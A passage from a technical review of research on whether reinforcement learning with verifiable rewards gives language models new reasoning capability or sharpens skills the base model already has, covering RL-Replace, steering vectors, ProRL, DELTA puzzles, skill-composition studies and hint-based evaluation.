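Starting the answer with the single word "Alright" recovered about a third of the RL gain. A likely reason is that the base model was trained on many worked solutions that open this way, so the word indicates what kind of document to continue. Zhang and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who describe "Alright" as a cue from Qwen3's training data. The exact share recovered is uncertain, because adding the word "I" halved it and the base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

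After the same opening, the RL model's later tokens added another 5.2 points (interval 3.1 to 7.6). Using the base model's top token at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the RL model's specific tokens rather than from avoiding random sampling.

Visible pauses such as "Wait", which reasoning models are known for, make up few of the important choices. Zhang and colleagues looked at 38 successful answers to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or the prefix "Re". Inserting pauses by rule was harmful. Forcing "Wait" whenever the base model began a new heading after a formula reduced pass@1 to 4.5%, and forcing both "Wait" and "Re" reduced it to 2.3%. Since the RL model itself writes "Wait" nearly six times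 per answer, the word helps only when it appears in the right places.

RL-Replace also had the highest coverage.

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| RL-Replace | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

RL-Replace leads the RL model by 6.1 points at k = 256, with an interval from 0.8 to 11.0, but the interval for its lead over the base model includes zero. Choosing randomly between the base and RL models for each whole answer, in proportions that matched RL-Replace's pass@1, reached only 61.5% at k = 256. The gain in coverage therefore seems to require mixing the models within an answer.

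These comparisons give each method the same number of attempts, but RL-Replace runs both models for every token and produces longer answers. As a result, 256 of its attempts take roughly as much computation as 980 from the base model. The base model's coverage rose by 9 points between 128 and 256 samples, so it might well score higher than RL-Replace at equal computation.

### Steering a base model towards reasoning

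Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, borrow the kind of step to take next, rather than finished tokens as RL-Replace does. They averaged a reasoning model's internal activations over each sentence it wrote. They then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input using only a few features from a learned list. Typical reasoning steps include checking a result, going back and setting a subgoal.

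For each category, they trained a steering vector that should make the base model take that kind of step when added to its activations about a third of the way through the network. To train the vector, they ran the base model on the reasoning model's solutions and adjusted the vector until the base model predicted the reasoning model's next token where the two models' predictions had differed. A small extra network set the vector's strength.

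When the finished hybrid answers a question, the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models' predictions differ, the program reads the reasoning model's activations, finds the active category and adds the matching vector to the base model.

For the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average across GSM8K, MATH-500 and a further set of MATH problems, while steering only about 5–12% of tokens. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the hybrids recovered 11% of the gap. They recovered essentially none of it for the two smallest distilled models and about 15–20% for the two largest. For QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, they recovered about 20%.

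Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The contrast between RL-trained and distilled models of the same size, at 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, supports this. But recovery can also be low because 15 vectors are too few to describe a distilled model's style, even if the base model already has the same reasoning steps.

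Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where the RL model's predictions differ most from its own, which complicates the claim about timing. Given one such position and one other, the base model was more uncertain at the first about 95% of the time. So a base model already contains much of the information about where a decision is needed, and more often lacks the right choice at that point.

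### What borrowed choices can prove

A method that consults the trained model may supply the skill it is meant to find in the base model. In RL-Replace, the trained model supplies about 250 tokens per answer, or 4% of the total. If the base model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in four, each would carry 2 bits of information, for a total of about 500 bits. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 numbers, so specifying it takes only about 10 bits. The supplied tokens could therefore convey a method the base model did not know, or even the answer itself.

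Zhang and colleagues show that the gain depends on a few hundred decisions per answer, and that the base model can write the text between them. They do not claim that RL created solutions the base model lacked, though their hybrid cannot rule this out.

Forcing "Alright" is much better evidence of elicitation. The word is the same for every problem, so it cannot contain a hint about any of them, and choosing it from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens adds only about 17 bits of information for the whole benchmark. Allowing for noise in the figure, the 35% it recovered must come almost entirely from what the base model already knew.

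Venhoff and colleagues' method falls between the two. Choosing one of 15 categories conveys at most 3.9 bits, and a category such as "check the result" reveals much less about a particular problem than a word or number does. The reasoning model also decides where to steer, which adds information. Their distilled models are a useful control because steering did not work for them, as it should have if access to a stronger model were enough. RL-Replace needs a similar control, such as repeating it with a second model fine-tuned on invented facts that the base model cannot know. If using 4% of that model's tokens recovered 90% of its score, the same result with an RL model would be no evidence that the skill was latent.

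Power sampling uses only the base model, so its successes are easier to interpret. When it raises a base model's MATH-500 score, the base model already had the skill and gave correct solutions a fairly high probability. Its failure on AIME counts against the idea that RL merely makes likely answers likelier. The base model solved 30% of those problems within 16 attempts, so it could produce many correct solutions, but favoring likely outputs did not find them.

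That failure does not rule out the broader form of sharpening. RLVR rewards correct answers, whereas power sampling has no information about correctness and can only favour outputs the base model already makes likely. When the model's most common answer is wrong, power sampling makes it more common, while RLVR can shift the model towards correct solutions it rarely writes.

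## Tasks the base model almost never solves

If a model fails thousands of attempts at a problem before RLVR and solves it most of the time afterwards, the improvement is hard to explain as sharpening. Such problems are the clearest test of whether training adds capability, but they also produce the fewest successful attempts for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

### Why training stalls near zero

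GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that are all wrong. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of eight contains a correct answer only 1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8% of the time. In the overtraining study by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, penalising every answer in an all-wrong group produced an update, but a penalty only moves the model away from answers it has already tried.

A whole training run draws many more samples. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 answers to each of 48 problems at every step, for a total of 768 answers per step. At a success rate of 0.1%, about half of the steps would include a correct answer. At a rate of one in a million, a correct answer would appear about once in 1,300 steps, so a run of a few hundred steps would probably never produce one.

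Researchers who report new capabilities have supplied the missing signal by training for a long time on many kinds of problems, giving credit for partly correct answers, or starting with easier combinations of the same skills.

### ProRL's puzzles

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that long training can produce new capability, in their paper on ProRL. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To keep its answers varied, they penalised movement away from a reference model and periodically reset that reference. According to Sun and colleagues, the evidence for new capability came from letter-based puzzles on which the starting model did poorly. The puzzles were part of Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks.

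Wu and colleagues, whose team included four of ProRL's authors, tested this claim with up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. On hard graph colouring, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. The starting model caught up on nine of the 15 puzzle types they single out and overtook ProRL on three others. On a leg-counting puzzle, for instance, ProRL scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

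ProRL kept its lead at every sample count on the remaining three tasks: one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a planning puzzle called boxnet, and colouring graphs with 20 vertices. These tasks are the best evidence in the ProRL results that training expanded what the model can solve. In the wider count, 39 of the 48 problems that the second ProRL model gained were also outside mathematics. Newly solved problems made up 3.6% of its successes outside mathematics, compared with 0.7% in mathematics. Long training can therefore help a model solve some problems that heavy sampling does not, but they are a small share of what the model solves.

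### Partial credit in DELTA

Sun and colleagues produced a much larger jump with DELTA, a set of artificial programming tasks. The main experiment uses Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. A factory can remove colours from the front of the strip, add colours to the end, and send the robot down different paths depending on the colours on the strip. The researchers wrote a new text language for these factories and explained it in the prompt. They also designed new puzzles, so no model could have memorised the solutions.

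In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The researchers then trained it on 742 other HAS puzzles with three reward schemes.

1. **Full credit only.** The model earned a reward only when its program passed every test. It made no progress.
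2. **Partial credit only.** The reward was the share of tests passed. This rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
3. **Partial credit, then full credit.** After the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 steps. The rate then rose suddenly, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

Training on partial credit probably levels off because a wrong program can still get much of the reward. If half of the tests call for rejection, a factory that rejects every robot scores 0.5 without reading the tape. But partial credit also favours programs that are valid and roughly right, and some of their variants will be fully correct. At a full-pass rate of 0.5%, each step would include about four correct programs, enough to provide a training signal under the stricter reward.

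On a harder family, PREPEND, the same warm-up slightly raised the share of tests passed, but no program passed them all. An alternative warm-up on other puzzles worked only when those puzzles were closely related to the target task. Practice on matching colour patterns led to near-mastery of HAS, but practice on puzzles of about the same difficulty that involved reading the colours as binary numbers did not.

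The HAS result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what it does in 128 attempts. It is weaker evidence about base models, because the starting model had already been instruction-trained. The 100 solved puzzles are also closer to one discovery than to 100 separate ones, because one general method for finding a sequence on a tape solves them all.

The comparison also gave training many more attempts than the starting model. Training sampled about 346,000 programs in the 450 steps before the jump, while the test of the starting model sampled 12,800, all of which failed. That result puts the starting model's average success rate below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the starting model would probably have failed the whole test, but it would have written three or four correct programs in 346,000 attempts. A fairer control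 would sample the starting model as many times as the training run did.

### Composing functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked the narrower question of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine two skills it already knows. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

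Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was first fine-tuned on correct worked solutions with the function definitions removed, so it had to memorise what each function does. The next stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded only correct final answers. One model trained on single functions (Level 1), another on pairs such as func_16(func_15(x)) (Level 2), and a third on both. The tests combined functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage.

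Training on single functions raised Level 1 accuracy to about 90% but left Level 2 below 25% and Levels 3 to 6 near zero. Training on pairs of functions raised Level 3 from 5% to about 30% and Level 4 from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on combinations that deep. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs improved Level 3 by less than one point, so the data alone did not produce the gain.

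If a model applies each function correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it should solve 0.9³ = 73% of Level 3 problems, but the model solved almost none. Unreliable steps can't explain a shortfall this large, so the model must have lacked something needed to link them. The errors after training on pairs also support this explanation. The model made far fewer mistakes such as ignoring one of the functions, and 55% of its remaining failures were errors in applying a single function.

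Llama probably already had the missing ability in other settings. Its pre-training data must have included a lot of code with nested function calls, so training may have brought out a familiar habit, working from the inside outwards, in an unfamiliar setting. In a transfer experiment, training on string pairs also helped a model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The model reached 35% on Level 3 problems, provided that it already had the basic Countdown skills. This result fits a general habit better than knowledge of particular string functions, which would not carry over to a number puzzle.

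In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) remove this uncertainty by pre-training their own model only on chains of simple symbol replacements. They therefore knew all of its training data and could check every step of its output. After reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers helped early, but the gains then levelled off. This is the cleanest evidence that reinforcement learning can build a strategy from simpler parts, though only in a small artificial language.

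Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied which combinations of skills a model learns first, representing each Countdown solution as a tree in which every branch is a smaller calculation. What the model learned carried over to problems with more numbers and to tree shapes it had not seen. The model mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and stayed weak on trees that were heavy on the right. So how soon a model learns a solution depends on the solution's structure as well as its number of steps.

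### Ten weak steps

Many of these gains could instead come from the model becoming more reliable at steps it could already perform sometimes, as in the earlier five-step example. If a model gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3¹⁰, or 0.0006%, and 256 samples have only a 0.15% chance of containing a correct solution. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

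Training can teach a model to solve ten-step problems even if it never samples a correct ten-step solution. The model solves two-step problems made of the same steps 9% of the time, so 53% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one correct answer. Practice on these short problems makes the model better at the steps, which also helps it solve the long ones. This may be how extended training on a mix of problems improves the model even on problems it almost never solved at first.

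In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations from four invented systems of algebra, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. In one system, the model adds the settings of three rotors, each marked with a letter, so that A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B. Of the problems that the models failed in all 128 samples before this training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. A model's accuracy on whole problems correlated strongly with the product of its accuracies on the individual steps, at 0.69 to 0.96.

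Despite the mechanism, Wang and colleagues count this as new capability, because they define capability by whether a model can solve a problem. But their cut-off for inability is loose, since a problem with no successes in 128 samples can still have a success rate of up to 2.3%. In their example, the success rate on a five-step problem rises from 0.3⁵ = 0.24% to 0.7⁵ = 17%. They describe the first rate as giving no successes in 128 samples, but it would give at least one 27% of the time. The model may therefore have been able to solve some of the 22.6% before training, given a few hundred more samples.

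Part of the gain could also come from learning the answer format. The grader required an exact match in notation such as BACK (ec), and rewards started near zero and rose sharply within 100 steps. A control trained only to write answers in the required notation would show how much of the gain came from the algebra.

### Practising the parts or the whole

In most experiments, practising steps separately isn't enough, which suggests that better steps aren't all that matters. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared separate and composed practice on data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program. Separate-skill tasks ask for one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of a list, while composed tasks ask for the final result of a series of operations. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct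 on each kind for the same number of training steps, using problems of length 5 to 10, and tested them on lengths up to 30.

| Composed task | Practice on separate skills | Practice on composed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One operation repeated | Slight gain | Clear gain |
| Insertions and deletions mixed | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
| Separate branches of work, merged later | Little gain, with accuracy soon near zero | Large gain, but a sharp decline on longer problems |

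Practice on composed tasks also kept or improved accuracy on the separate skills. The mixed-operation result also held for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. On the branching tasks, every model was almost perfect at the individual operations, so weakness at those operations can't explain the failures.

He and colleagues give two reasons for the asymmetry. Errors multiply over a long series, and a model trained on single operations with clean inputs never learns to work from the states that arise midway through a longer task. However, the composed group also got far more practice from the same number of training steps, because a composed problem with eight operations exercises the skill eight times. Matching the total number of operations would be a better control.

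Other studies found similar results. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier mathematics benchmark from Sun's team, models that had mastered two skills separately almost always failed problems that needed both. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gave a model trained on three-function problems 300 steps of further reinforcement learning. Further training on single functions raised accuracy on unseen four-function problems by 10 points, to 14.8%, while further training on three-function problems raised it much more.

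These results seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' success with single operations, possibly because the tasks differ. Each of Wang's problems repeats one kind of operation at most five times, a setting in which He and colleagues also saw some benefit. Yuan's problems require the model to switch between functions and recall what each does.

DELTA contains another exception. After training on six separate kinds of bouncing-ball simulation, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two kinds, compared with almost none before. Sun and colleagues suggest that pieces of code can simply be joined, while a mathematical proof may need a new idea to connect its parts. Accuracy stayed near zero on simulations that required a new kind of solution, such as finding a starting position that makes the ball repeat its path exactly.

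### A few complete solutions make the difference

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning creates capability, because the result depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu measures whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of samples, and whether it can carry out each required step when someone sets that step up for it. The second measure is scored by the weakest step.

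The experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem combines F and G in a sequence of two to four operations. Qu fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of examples and then gave them all the same GRPO training. The reward required every intermediate result to be correct.

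| Examples before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 2–9% | 17–40% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0%, 0% and 48% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 7–63% | 31–98% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 53–99% | 87–99% |

Models that could perform only F stayed at zero on the test problems after reinforcement learning. More surprisingly, so did two of the three models that could perform both operations almost perfectly. Reinforcement learning improved every group of models that had already solved some test problems, including the group trained on G only inside combinations.

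Gemma-3-1B, the one apparent exception, solved no test problems before training and 48% of them afterwards. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples each, which suggests a success rate of roughly one in 20,000. At that rate, the 9,600 test samples would probably contain no successes. Such rare successes can be enough for training to work because all the problems use the same two operations, so rewarding a success on one problem also makes success on the others more likely.

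Testing individual steps was less useful. The models that had seen G only inside combinations scored almost zero on G alone, yet they used it correctly in complete solutions. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that testing the steps adds anything to counting complete solutions. The experiments also use small models and operations much simpler than real reasoning.

The need for a few complete solutions helps to reconcile Yuan and colleagues' result with *Select and Improve* (2026), which notes the tension between the two. *Select and Improve* trained models on chains of small algebra problems and found that reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts only if the model had already seen worked two-part examples. Without them, the model gained nothing, even though it could solve each part. But Yuan's model already solved 5% of Level 3 problems before reinforcement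 learning, and it trained on pairs, the easiest combinations. The models that gained nothing in *Select and Improve* started with chains of three or more and probably had no successes to learn from.

In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), most of the improvement came from supervised practice before reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy on combinations of four string functions stayed below 3%, even after 80 million tokens of training. Supervised practice on combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, accuracy was 48% after supervised practice and 61% after reinforcement learning.

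Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, make a stronger claim. From experiments in which models write programs, they conclude that supervised examples teach models to combine skills, and that reinforcement learning maintains this ability but doesn't extend it to deeper combinations. That can't be true in general, because both Yuan's models and those in *Select and Improve* went on to solve longer chains than their supervised examples contained. But it agrees with the rest of the evidence on the need to check what earlier training supplied before crediting reinforcement learning with a new combination.

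### Measuring progress below the noise floor

A benchmark score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to solving a problem, but an evaluator can measure this by giving the model hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues define a hint level H, where H = 0 is the original benchmark, and provide three kinds of hint.

- **Truncation** shows the first part of a correct solution, reworded so that it does not give away the answer.
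- **Masking** shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden at random.
- **Logit mixing** adds H times a stronger model's raw token scores to those of the model under test before picking each token.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without hints. On GSM8K without hints, models in the Delphi series trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at the noise floor. When the evaluators showed them the solution with half its words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

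The researchers fit all the scores in a series with one formula:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

where C is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation or model size, σ is the logistic function, and A and L are the upper and lower limits of the curve. F is a floor for models that have not yet started to improve. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ says how much extra scale one unit of hint is worth.

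For example, suppose A is 1, L and F are 0, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8, and a model scores 0.09% without hints. Ten times more training computation raises this score to 0.67%, but a test of 100 problems would probably show no successes before the increase and at most one or two after. At a hint level of 0.5, the same increase raises the score from 5% to 27%, which the same test would easily detect.

The formula, fitted only to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times more to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. A forecast without hints was 13 points too low. Across several model series and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This study compares models of different sizes, and nobody has yet shown that the formula holds before and after reinforcement learning. The basic measurement, which gives both models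 the same hints and compares their curves, should still work there.

Revealing a solution one step at a time can also show whether a model is weak at many steps or missing one. Qu calls the result a handoff curve. The table compares two hypothetical models on a ten-step problem. One gets each step right with probability 0.3. The other gets the sixth step right with probability 0.0001 and each of the other nine with probability 0.9.

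| Steps revealed | Ten weak steps | One missing step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.007% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 66% |
| 9 | 30% | 90% |

A model that often makes errors at every step of a solution and a model that lacks one necessary step would both score zero on an ordinary benchmark, but they respond differently to hints that reveal the solution step by step. The first model's success rate rises by the same factor with each revealed step, while the second's jumps once the hint includes the step it lacks. If training lets the first model solve the problem, better execution is enough to explain the gain, but in the second model, training has probably made available an idea that the model almost never had.

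Each kind of hint has a weakness. A truncated solution makes little difference until it includes most of the full solution. Logit mixing lets a stronger model supply tokens, so success may partly reflect that model's ability, as with RL-Replace. A partial solution in someone else's style may also help one model more than another for reasons unrelated to the missing skill.

### What would count as a new capability

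The researchers in this dispute use different definitions, and the evidence each one requires is different.

| A capability is new if ... | Evidence that would count | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The base model could never write the solution | None, because the model gives every possible text some probability | None |
| The base model fails within a stated number of samples | Repeated success after training, where the base model failed at least as many samples as the training run used | DELTA's HAS puzzles, though the untrained model had far fewer attempts |
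| The success rate goes from negligible to usable | Rates before and after training, with enough samples to tell 0.2% from 2% | Wang and colleagues' 22.6% of failed problems |
| The model combines skills that it could previously use only separately | High accuracy on each part, a combined score far below their product before training, and a large rise on combinations of held-out skills | Yuan and colleagues' string functions |
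| The training had to supply the skill | Failure of prompts, hints and very small adapters that do bring out a known skill in the same model, and a high count of bits absorbed | None, since nobody has counted the bits in these experiments |

The ten-step problem with weak steps meets the second and third definitions but not the fourth, because the combined score was never below the product of the scores on its parts. Yuan's result meets the fourth but might fail the fifth, if a short prompt telling the model to apply the inner function first worked just as well. That prompt would be very easy to try, and any experiment that claims a new combination of skills should include it.
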